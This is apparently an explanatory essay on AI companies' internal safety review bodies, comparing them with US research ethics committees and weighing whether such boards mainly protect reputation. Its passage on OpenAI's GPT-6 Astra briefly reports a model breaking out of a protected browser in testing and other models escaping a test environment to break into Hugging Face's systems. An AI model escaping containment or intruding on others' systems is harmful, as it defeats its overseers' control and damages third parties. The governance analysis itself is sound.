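The committee has considerable formal power and has used it to request delays, but the extent of that power is harder to establish. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security", and that the committee has no known staff of its own. The Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, provides only that the committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them. The later agreements go further, and they are the better guide to what the committee can do because OpenAI made them with law enforcement officials.

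For models offered in the EU, the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides them, also oversee severe risks under European rules.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The May 2025 version, since revised, required the company to appoint a responsible scaling officer, an employee who made sure that staff followed the policy. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, whether its safeguards were adequate and whether to release it. Before releasing a model, they had to tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about their decision. Changes to the policy required the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust first.

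The officer therefore takes part in the decision itself, unlike OpenAI's advisory group. But the post is not independent of management. In 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders.

Anthropic has a structure unusual among AI developers, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors. The trustees must balance shareholders' financial interests with the public interest, and they choose new trustees themselves. The number of directors they can elect has grown over time to a majority of the board. They do not approve models. If the board allowed a release that the trustees thought reckless, they could replace the directors responsible, but probably not before the model was out.

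Investors who want faster releases cannot choose most of Anthropic's directors. How much this protects the public depends on whether the trustees would remove a director against management's wishes.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind has two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether a project should go ahead and on what conditions, based on Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council focuses on extreme risks from future systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google added a firmer requirement. Once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, "the appropriate corporate governance body" must find the company's written safety case for it adequate before general release. Google named both councils as examples,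 along with a compliance council elsewhere in the company, but did not commit to including anyone from outside.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, founded in 2019, has the broadest remit of the bodies described here. It maintains the Responsible AI Standard, a set of requirements for teams that build AI products. Under the 2022 version, a team must report to the office any "sensitive use", meaning one that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. This definition includes harms far less severe than mass deaths, so a tool for screening job applicants would count. An advisory committee called Aether supplies technical and ethical expertise. For the most capable models, however, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision under Microsoft's 2025 framework. They receive a recommendation and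 can decline to approve it.

Meta runs two separate kinds of review. In one, set out in its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, a leadership team decides whether to approve the company's most advanced models, ask for more testing or require further protection. Under the framework, Meta should not release a model it rates as high risk and should stop developing one it rates as critical.

The other kind covers ordinary products and developed largely in response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC required the company, now Meta, to review every new or changed product for privacy risks before launch. It also had to appoint compliance officers whom only an independent committee of the board could remove. Mark Zuckerberg cannot dismiss them, and no safety reviewer at the other four companies is known to have such strong protection. But the settlement covers only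 privacy, and Meta sets its own rules for the other risks it has added to its review process. NPR reported in 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Meta said that people would still assess new and complicated issues.

The table compares these bodies with a US research ethics committee. Where companies have published different versions of their rules, it uses the versions described above.

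| Body | Who appoints it | What it reviews | Power to stop | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research ethics committee | The institution; at least one member must be unaffiliated | Risks to people taking part in research | Can refuse a study, or suspend one under way | Nobody at the institution can approve a study it has refused |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designated person | Models that might pose severe risks, and their safeguards | None; it recommends | Chief executive or designated person |
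| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Drawn from the OpenAI Foundation's board | Safety and security across OpenAI | Can require protections or halt a release | Unclear; OpenAI has not published the full terms |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Anthropic | Severe risks from models, and compliance with its policy | Shares the decision with the chief executive | The board of directors |
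| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | The company's direction, through its choice of directors | None over a model; can remove directors it elects | No other shareholders vote on the directors it elects |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Company management | Projects, releases and the case for a model's safety | Can withhold approval where Google has assigned them the decision | Google names no appeal body |
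| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Company management | Sensitive uses of AI, and compliance with company rules | Can set requirements for product teams | Senior executives |
| Meta's leadership team for advanced models | Company management | Severe risks from advanced models | Can withhold approval | Chief executive and board |

Most of the companies' entries share a weakness, which is that the people who can overrule the reviewers are also responsible for the company's commercial success. OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's trust are the clearest attempts to avoid this. The committee belongs to the board of a non-profit, and the trust's power comes from its special class of shares.

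### What a research ethics committee may consider

A research ethics committee has more power to block a study than most company reviewers have to block a model, but the law limits it to a much narrower question. The US Common Rule (45 CFR part 46) applies to research on people that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply similar standards to research the rule doesn't cover.

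A committee must have at least five members. At least one must be concerned mainly with scientific matters and at least one with non-scientific matters. At least one must have no other connection to the institution and no immediate relative who is connected to it. Members may not take part in reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest. By that standard, no member of OpenAI's advisory group could review an OpenAI model, since they all work for the company.

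The committee checks that the researcher has kept risks to participants as low as a sound study allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given any benefit to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It also considers consent, privacy and whether participants are selected fairly. Under the regulation, however, the risks it considers should not include "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. This limit is sensible because without it, a committee could refuse a study because its members disliked the policies that the findings might support.

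Unlike an ethics committee, which protects research volunteers, a safety review body at an AI company focuses on people who have usually not agreed to take part in anything and may never use the product. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the Safety Advisory Group would ask how likely that was and how the company could prevent it. An ethics committee reviewing a study of the same model would ask whether the volunteers using it were safe and had consented. Under the Common Rule, the committee should leave later misuse of the findings to others.

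AI developers could usefully copy the ethics committee's composition and its power to refuse. But copying its mandate would not solve the problem of reviewing AI models, because a body with that mandate would have to ignore most of the danger.

Some harms also fall outside both mandates. A chatbot that left many users emotionally dependent on it would be a serious ethical problem. If an academic with federal funding tested that effect on volunteers, an ethics committee would normally review the plan. If a company released the chatbot as a product, the Common Rule would not apply, and the harm would probably not meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of "severe". OpenAI addresses persuasion and emotional well-being through other policies, including its published rules for how its models should behave. Microsoft's definition of a sensitive use fits this kind of harm better because it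 includes psychological injury to an individual.

### One study and one model

The difference in authority is easiest to see by following a project through each process. Imagine that a psychologist at a US university, with a federal grant, wants to know whether talking to a chatbot every day for two months helps lonely students. The study would go through these steps:

1. The university decides whether the study needs review. The Common Rule exempts some low-risk research, including certain brief and harmless experiments on adults. Two months of daily conversations with lonely people would be unlikely to qualify. Federal guidance advises universities not to let researchers make this decision about their own work.
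2. The committee chair, or an experienced member whom the chair picks, may handle the review alone if the risk is minimal and the study fits an approved category. This reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes, but cannot refuse it. Only the full committee can do that.
3. The full committee considers any study that does not qualify for the shorter route. A majority of members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns are non-scientific, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. They might require the psychologist to watch for signs of distress and to tell students where to find a counsellor. If they refuse the study, they must give written reasons and let the psychologist respond.
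4. University officials can still block a study that the committee has approved, perhaps because it costs too much. They cannot approve one that the committee has refused.
5. The committee keeps its authority after the study begins. It can suspend or end its approval if the psychologist breaks its conditions or if students suffer unexpected serious harm.

At each step, the university's managers can make the review stricter but not more lenient. They choose the committee's members, and Hedgecoe's British cases showed that managers can influence a committee without overruling it. Even so, a dean who wanted the study to go ahead would have to change the committee's mind.

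OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the most informative model to follow, because it was the first that the company rated Critical in any area. The division of responsibility below comes from the Preparedness Framework and the agreements with the attorneys general, and the dates come from OpenAI's announcements in August and September 2026:

1. OpenAI's staff test the model. They start with automated tests and can add more intensive work, such as having experts try to use the model for attacks. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a "Capabilities Report". On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity.
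2. The advisory group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the chief executive can reject its conclusion. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra had crossed this one. In tests by experts, it had broken out of a well-protected web browser using flaws that nobody had previously found.
3. Management decides whether development can continue, and the board committee can intervene. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for future versions until it had set stricter security requirements. It restarted the largest on 28 August.
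4. Staff describe the planned protections in a "Safeguards Report". The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections inadequate and propose changes. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that they were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in a set of tests that used tricks to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for an earlier model.
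5. The chief executive or designated person decides whether to release the model. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.
6. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release or require more protection, and the framework also allows the board to reverse management's decision.

OpenAI published much about Astra's abilities and protections, but neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued on the day of release, identifies who approved the model. Outsiders can tell who was supposed to decide at each step, but not whether the advisory group recommended the release or what the board committee did. The pause in training is also hard to attribute to the review process. It followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that other models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in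 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both that incident and the early findings about Astra as reasons for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards.

Astra also reached the Critical threshold before OpenAI had finished writing the rules for that level. The company had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model got that far, but it was still rewriting its rules on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising Astra's protections instead of drawing them from an existing standard. OpenAI can reply that it delayed the model and tested the protections before release, which was the framework's main purpose. But the company set the standard and judged whether it had met that standard within the same few weeks. An ethics committee cannot set its own standard,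 because the federal government writes the Common Rule.

OpenAI has since moved some of its review earlier. It had already introduced an alignment test that a model like Astra must pass before staff can use it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. This brings its process closer to that of an ethics committee, which must approve a study before the first volunteer takes part. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a review just before public release would have come too late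 to prevent it.

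## The case that internal boards mainly protect reputation

Critics of internal review bodies think AI developers benefit from having reviewers whom commercial managers can overrule. In their view, a board is valuable to a company because it reassures regulators, customers and employees, which it can do without ever changing a product.

The most persuasive version of this argument assumes that the reviewers are sincere and looks at how organisations behave. Sociologists made the same case about schools, hospitals and employers decades before AI companies had ethics boards.

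### Legitimacy and symbolic compliance

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt departments and procedures partly because society regards them as proper, even though they may do little for the organisation's work. The usual explanation was that formal structure helps managers coordinate employees. A company would look negligent without safety rules, so it puts up No Smoking signs whether or not anyone enforces them. It may also commission economic forecasts that nobody there reads or believes. The forecasts reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can show that they followed prudent procedures.

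Such structures can get in the way of daily work. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations cope by decoupling, or keeping the formal structure separate from what employees do. Organisations set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan's example is a hospital that treats patients but tries to ignore information on cure rates. Organisations also keep inspection to a minimum, since an inspector might expose the gap. Outsiders often go along with this because accepting a credential is easier than checking the work behind it.

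An ethics board fits this account well because the harms it prevents are hard to count, and Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to rely more on appearances when their output is hard to evaluate. But their argument is theoretical, and they end the article by proposing studies that could test it. They took no position on whether decoupled structures do good overall. They also wrote that the good faith such structures generate is "in no way fraudulent", since people who commit themselves publicly to a procedure may work harder to make it succeed.

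The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied similar reasoning to vague laws in a 1992 article on civil rights in American workplaces. According to *Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. They tried many responses, and those that succeeded in showing effort spread. In symbolic compliance, an employer creates an office or a grievance procedure that signals attention to the law, and gets credit for it whether or not discrimination falls.

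Edelman later argued that courts reinforced the process. According to Christopher Hamerton's review of Edelman's work, judges deferred to the compliance structures that companies had built, so companies helped shape the law meant to govern them. AI developers have a similar opportunity when they write their own safety frameworks and judge whether they have met them. Regulators would be repeating the deference Edelman described if they accepted a safety committee as proof of care.

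A symbolic office may still be useful, however. According to the summary of a research grant that Edelman held in the 1990s, listed in the database Grantome, earlier research gave few clues about whether internal legal structures made employees more likely to assert their rights.

### Ethics in place of regulation

Ethics washing means signalling a commitment to ethics without acting on it. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), technology policy researcher Ben Wagner argued that much of the debate about technology ethics gave companies and governments an easy alternative to binding rules. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. The same speaker accepted no responsibility for a scandal in which the company received health data on 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and blamed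 the British government instead.

Wagner did not dismiss all ethics work. He proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical commitment seriously:

- The company involves the people affected early and regularly.
- Someone independent and external oversees the process.
- The company explains how and why it reached its decisions.
- It applies a stable list of standards and can justify choosing them.
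- It does not use ethics as a substitute for human rights.
- It states how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens when they conflict.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group falls short on at least two of these, because it has no outside members and OpenAI did not say what the group recommended about GPT-6 Astra.

Wagner's evidence is mostly anecdotal. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, provide more. They interviewed 17 people at established technology companies with a large presence in California. Most were "ethics owners", employees whose job included responsibility for ethics across the company. The researchers found that three beliefs common in the industry limited what these employees could do:

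- Many people in the industry believed that its talented engineers were the best judges of ethical problems. An engineer could therefore dismiss an outsider's concern as technically unrealistic.
- They expected technical solutions, such as checklists and software that tests for bias. Completing a checklist can give the impression that a team has dealt with ethics.
- They treated the market as the limit of what was possible. A senior research leader said that if an ethics process was a roadblock that added no value, people would ignore it "because they don't have to".

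One engineer admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Another interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money". These remarks suggest that companies value ethics work partly for its effect on outsiders. But the ethics owners were not acting as publicists, and one spent a fair amount of her paid time criticising the industry. Metcalf and colleagues worried that companies would absorb this work into business as usual, which is closer to decoupling than to deceit. The researchers did not measure whether the ethics work made any product safer or more harmful.

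### How a board could protect a company without restraining it

Taken together, these works suggest how a company could gain trust from a board that has little influence:

1. The company creates the board and chooses its members. It can pick people with impressive reputations who are unlikely to cause trouble.
2. The company sets the remit. It might ask whether a facial recognition system is equally accurate for everyone, but leave out whether to sell the system to the police.
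3. The company controls the information. Members who visit a few times a year learn about the projects that managers choose to show them.
4. The company can ignore the board's advice or dissolve the board. Members who want to keep their influence therefore have a reason to hold back some objections.
5. The company gains trust as soon as it announces the board. Any restraint comes later, and only if members learn of a problem, object to it and persuade managers to act.

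The last step matters most because it means the company benefits before the board has done anything. A chief executive might sincerely intend to listen and still find, when an important launch is at risk, that the company already has most of what it wanted from the board.

The argument is strongest for outside advisory councils and committees of managers. It is weaker for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust because management does not fully control either body, although management still strongly influences what their members know.

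### Google's 2019 advisory council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. It had earlier dropped its contract for Project Maven, in which its AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, after thousands of employees protested. Google set up the council to avoid another backlash, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*.

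The council's eight members were to meet four times during 2019 and offer "diverse perspectives to inform our work", wrote Google's president of global affairs (Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). Google planned to publish a report summarising their discussions, but did not promise to follow their advice. AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week* (2019) quotes Vox's Kelsey Piper, who called a seat on the council "an unpaid, toothless position". Piper doubted that four meetings were enough even to understand everything Google was doing with AI.

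Google's announcement listed the members' positions at Oxford, Carnegie Mellon and other institutions, but said the members did not speak for those institutions. Google could therefore gain credibility from the universities without giving them any part in the review, a smaller concession than Facebook made with Social Science One.

Two of the appointments were controversial. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, as MIT Technology Review noted. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Google employees objected to past comments of hers that they considered anti-trans and anti-immigrant. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates signed a petition for her removal, according to Common Dreams (2019). Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon, turned down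 his seat. On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google said the council "can't function as we wanted" and closed it before it had ever met.

Much of this supports the critics. Google picked the members without explaining its criteria, and it ended the council by adding a note to the original announcement. Its employees, who had no formal review power, had more effect on the company than the council. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness advised Google to give any successor the authority to refuse projects.

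The episode cannot show how the council would have behaved, though. One member, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, wrote that the first meeting would have spent a day testing a proposed policy on facial recognition (Bryson (2019), in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*). That was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from members. Bryson told the Associated Press that she did not think the council was just for show, though she believed that companies like Google wanted to demonstrate they had tried their best, partly out of concern about liability (O'Brien and Lerman (2019), in *Tech titans declare AI ethics concerns*). A company that only wanted famous names would have had little reason to show them an unfinished policy on such a sensitive subject. It is unknown whether Google would have changed the policy on their advice.

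### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American maker of the Taser stun gun, is a better test because its board worked for several years before it broke down. The board's 13 members included specialists in AI, privacy, law enforcement and civil liberties, and they advised the company on the ethics of its products (Henriquez (2022), in *Axon Ethics Board members resign*).

In 2022 Axon's ethics board voted against a pilot study of drones armed with Tasers. Members thought Axon had not considered all the possible safety risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers*. Then, in May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. About a week later, Axon announced that it would develop the drones to stop mass shootings. It planned to station them in schools and other public places and link them to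 AI surveillance. Fortune (2022) reported that the board had voted only a week before chief executive Rick Smith decided to go ahead, and that Smith had been promoting the idea since at least 2019.

Nine members resigned on 6 June. They said they had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement (MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022)). They also accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them, according to Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022). Smith paused the project the same day.

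The critics are right about the first part of this story. Axon asked for advice, received a clear answer and did the opposite, on a project its founder had wanted for years. But in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members wrote that for a time they had seen their influence in some of the company's decisions.

Their resignations may also have stopped the project, which their vote had not done. The newsletter article *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone* credits the members with stopping it. EFF (2022), a digital rights group that employed one of the nine, thanked both the members and the many people who had objected on social media, and described the plan as thwarted only "for now". The timing suggests that the resignations mattered, but the public criticism came in the same few days, so it is impossible to isolate their effect. If the resignations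 did make the difference, the members had some power over Axon because it relied on their good names, though they could use that power fully only once, by leaving.

### Ethics staff who had to persuade

Most ethics work in technology companies is routine and never reaches the news. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines how employees do this work. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Most interviewees were current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies with about 6,000 employees or more. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, and the researchers interviewed them to learn how colleagues saw the ethics staff. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

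Product teams were generally friendly to the ethics staff but did not have to follow the staff's recommendations. Product managers controlled the time and money for each project, and senior managers set launch dates. An ethics specialist who wanted a better dataset might have to persuade a product team to pay for it out of its own budget. Some specialists prepared by finding out who on a team had the most influence. One, whom the researchers call Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and presented herself as someone who could help them make a better product.

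Company targets made it harder for ethics staff to persuade other teams. Those teams had goals for revenue or user numbers, and they expected similarly precise evidence from anyone who wanted to slow them down. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than limiting it. He never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Each reorganisation could break up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on.

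Interviewees also described risks to their careers. One man left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to act as a whistleblower if a problem surfaced around a launch, and he had no protection. The researchers found that people from marginalised groups often felt these risks most.

The study is good evidence of decoupling, because these companies had ethics teams and published principles, yet the outcome of a review often depended on whether one employee got along with another. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal, but it suggests that some of these teams were better known outside the company than inside.

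The 25 interviewees are not a representative sample either. Many people refused to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements, and those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated. But the people with the most damaging stories may also have been the least free to talk. The researchers do not name the companies, so nobody can compare the accounts with what the companies released. Most of the examples concern fairness in ordinary products, and reviewers of catastrophic risk at today's AI developers may have a stronger position.

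A few interviewees, however, worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of each project and a committee's approval for any sensitive use. They mostly liked the system, which suggests that formal authority can make ethics work depend less on personal persuasion. Ali and colleagues reject the simple version of the ethics-washing charge, because ethics staff did sometimes get products changed.

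### Motives and effects

The critics have good evidence that companies want reputational benefits from ethics work, but this does not show that the work has no other effect. A company that fears a scandal has a reason to find dangerous products before the public does, so a reviewer who can warn it about them is useful. Similarly, restaurants want good hygiene ratings for selfish reasons, but their customers still benefit from cleaner kitchens.

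Protecting a company's reputation may not protect the public when a harm is hard to trace. If a chatbot gave someone instructions for a weapon and the news came out, the developer would suffer too. But a chatbot that made millions of people slightly lonelier might never damage its developer's reputation. A board that served only to protect reputation would therefore take the first danger seriously and neglect the second. This criticism is more precise than the charge of ethics washing, and it could apply even to a board that prevents some serious accidents.

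Google's council and Axon's board also protected their companies badly. Google's council attracted a week of hostile coverage that the company would have avoided by not creating it. Axon had wanted its board members for their standing, and they used that standing to tell the public that they had lost faith in the company. Critics can reply that these cases are famous because they went wrong, and that a board that successfully shields its company will rarely make the news. That is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to disprove if they treat both a scandal and the absence of one as evidence that a board is a sham.

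In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) agrees that ethics washing is on the rise but argues that condemnation of it has encouraged "ethics bashing". This trivialises ethics and moral philosophy by equating them with things like company boards and self-regulation schemes. Critics who make this mistake accept the company's own definition of ethics and then reject ethics along with the company. Bietti's objection doesn't defend any particular board, but it means that a weak board is a reason to demand better moral scrutiny of a product, including from people outside the company, rather than to stop asking moral questions about it.

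*Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (Taylor and Dencik, 2020) drew on interviews with people in industry, activists and scholars, and found considerable variation in how companies use ethics. A general verdict on internal boards is therefore likely to be wrong about some of them.

### What the view predicts

If internal boards mainly protect reputation, they should rarely refuse anything that matters commercially. But a low number of known refusals is weak evidence on its own. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, and a team that consults reviewers early may drop a bad idea before anyone has to refuse it. The most informative cases are those in which reviewers opposed a project that senior managers wanted. In one such case, Axon's drone, the board's vote did not stop the project.

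If internal boards mainly protect reputation, we would also expect a company to publicise its board's existence and members' credentials, but not the board's recommendations or how managers responded to them. In a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), Vox proposed that any successor to Google's council make specific recommendations in public, and that Google say whether it had followed them and why. A company may have good reasons to remove parts of a recommendation, such as protecting trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but these seldom require it to hide whether its reviewers objected.

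Finally, if internal boards mainly protect reputation, we would expect companies to remove or sideline reviewers who object, since a reviewer who criticises the company no longer reassures anyone. Neither of the two best-known cases clearly fits this prediction. Google closed its council before the members had reviewed anything, because employees objected to one of them. Axon ignored its board, but the nine members who left chose to resign.

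## The case that internal boards can restrain a company

A company may create a review board to protect its reputation and then find that it has to do what the board asks. On this view, the board's influence comes from the same concern for reputation that critics object to. Managers cannot easily ignore the board if customers, regulators or the company's own engineers would react badly to a release that the board opposed.

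In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (2025), Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, public policy researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, offer a theory that supports this view. They think AI developers commonly use symbolic ethics offices for ethics washing, but to identify a symbolic office, they first had to work out what a powerful one would look like.

### What gives an office power

Biddle and colleagues define ethics washing by whether a company's behaviour sufficiently matches the commitment it signals. Some other writers define it by intention, such as advertising ethics to hold off regulation. Biddle and colleagues accept that intentions can matter, but they wanted a definition that outsiders could apply, and outsiders can observe what a company does more easily than why it does it.

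Under this definition, a company could set up a board purely for publicity and still not be ethics washing, provided it then behaved as advertised. A company that harmed people without ever claiming to be ethical would not be ethics washing either, though its conduct might be worse.

Power, in their account, is the ability to get others to do something they would not otherwise do. To explain how a department acquires it, they use a theory that the organisation researcher David Hickson and colleagues published in 1971. A department has power if it meets three conditions:

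1. It copes with uncertainty that affects the rest of the organisation.
2. The organisation cannot easily replace it.
3. It is central. Its work connects with that of many other departments, and the organisation's main business would quickly suffer if it stopped.

A department must meet all three conditions to some degree to have power, and it has more power the more fully it meets them. A company's lawyers usually meet them well. Lawsuits are unpredictable, few other employees can handle them, and a large deal cannot close until the lawyers have checked the contract. Engineers may do what the lawyers ask even if they find them tiresome.

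Biddle and colleagues conclude that an ethics office is more than symbolic if, and only if, it has this kind of power. That conclusion is too simple, because they concede that a powerless office might do some good, for instance if its posters led a researcher to consider a harm she would otherwise have missed. A powerful office might also use its influence badly. The three conditions therefore help more in judging whether an office could restrain a company than whether it does.

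### Where the pressure comes from

A safety office meets these conditions only if the company needs the office to solve a problem. Biddle and colleagues expect such problems to come from the public, governments or powerful people inside the company.

Customers can refuse to buy a product, and campaigners can organise protests or push for new laws. Independent bodies could also certify products that pass a stricter ethical review, which would give companies a commercial reason to submit to one.

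Governments can create a need for internal reviewers. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and requires an assessment before certain high-risk systems go on sale, so a company needs people who can get a product through the assessment. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's frontier AI law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The group's founder told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little, since a developer basically has to choose its own safety plan and follow it. But penalties could run into millions of dollars. Whether or not the allegation was correct, the threat of a fine gives a reviewer an argument that a product manager cannot dismiss as a matter of opinion.

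A company's senior managers, major investors and hard-to-replace employees can all demand higher standards. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a burst of dissent at Anthropic in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models there and at OpenAI, resigned and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety testing team, stayed but said that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The timing does not show that the dissent influenced him, but a company that competes for a small number of researchers has good reason to listen to them.

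Biddle and colleagues doubt that any of these pressures is easy to sustain. Campaign groups run short of money, and consumers cannot see what happens inside a developer. Politicians may depend on technology companies for donations. Well-meaning managers also have shares, careers and reputations to think about.

### An advisory council and a release committee

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, and its testers find that the model sometimes helps users write malicious software. The company has an advisory council of eight professors who meet every three months. It also has a committee of five employees, and no model can be released without the committee's approval.

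The council does little to reduce the uncertainty, because it will not meet until after the launch. The company could easily replace it by asking other professors for similar advice. It is not central either, because no engineer would have to change plans if it closed. Biddle and colleagues reach largely the same conclusion about Google's 2019 council.

The committee handles an important uncertainty and is central to the company's work, because the launch cannot go ahead until it decides whether the test results are acceptable. It is less obvious whether the committee is hard to replace. Few people understand both the model and how criminals might use it, but that expertise will not protect the members if the chief executive can immediately appoint a more agreeable committee. The rule requiring the committee's approval is also weak if managers can easily rewrite it.

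By this reasoning, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is central to the release process but poorly protected, since the chief executive appoints its members and can reject their advice. The company's Safety and Security Committee is harder to bypass. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, this committee can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The OpenAI Foundation must also tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

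### How protecting a reputation can require restraint

An auditor's signature improves a company's reputation only because investors believe the auditor would refuse to sign false accounts. A safety board's approval could reassure customers and regulators in the same way, if they thought the board might have refused. A company that publicly overruled its board whenever they disagreed would soon lose the trust that the board was meant to bring.

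In the 1971 theory, a possible scandal is one of the uncertainties that the board handles for the company. Biddle and colleagues expect a powerful office both to help a company avoid unethical behaviour and to "signal such avoidance externally", and they see no contradiction between the two. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) argue in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a legally separate board would be a more credible commitment than an internal one because it would be more independent, and that the public might see the company as more responsible as a result.

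Concern for reputation restrains a company only if outsiders are likely to find out that it ignored its board. Auditors publish their opinions, so investors notice when one refuses to sign. If outsiders cannot tell a strict safety board from a lax one, both will earn the company the same trust, and the lax one will restrict it less.

### Powerful offices that still serve ethics washing

Biddle and colleagues describe three kinds of office that have real power and yet allow a company to claim more than it delivers:

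- An *under-resourced* office acts on its principles but is too small for the company it oversees. It might review early research projects carefully and never look at finished products.
- A *selectively committed* office enforces its rules most of the time but lets a product skip review when a deadline is close. Everyone involved may honestly believe that the product is safe.
- A *co-opted* office does good work in some areas and helps to hide misconduct in others. It might make sure that research volunteers give proper consent while covering up a scandal that would cost the company money.

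The most obvious danger for OpenAI's committee is a lack of resources. In November 2025 it had four part-time members and no permanent staff. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, told the 80,000 Hours podcast (2025) that leaving the job to four volunteer directors would be "a big failure mode". He also worried that they might lack the nerve to block a product worth billions of dollars. The non-profit can get information and employees from the company under a services agreement, but those employees would have to consider their careers there. Whitmer wanted the committee to hire its own staff.

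An understaffed committee may also be unable to examine every release closely. It then has to choose which ones to approve with little scrutiny, and the company's deadlines may influence that choice.

### Questions that outsiders can ask

To help journalists, regulators and researchers tell a powerful office from a symbolic one, Biddle and colleagues drew up a list of questions to investigate. Among them are:

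- Does the office give research teams specific requirements, and do they consistently follow them?
- Which projects need its approval before they can go ahead?
- Has it ever refused a project or required substantial changes?
- What would go wrong for the company if the office did not exist?
- How do its budget and staff compare with those of the research teams?
- Can the company dismiss its members, and under what conditions?
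- Are current and former employees free to criticise the company about ethics or risk?

They argue that a company that advertises its ethics is obliged to answer such questions in good faith. If it refuses or replies with marketing material, outsiders have reason to suspect ethics washing but not proof of it, since a company might take ethics seriously and still answer badly.

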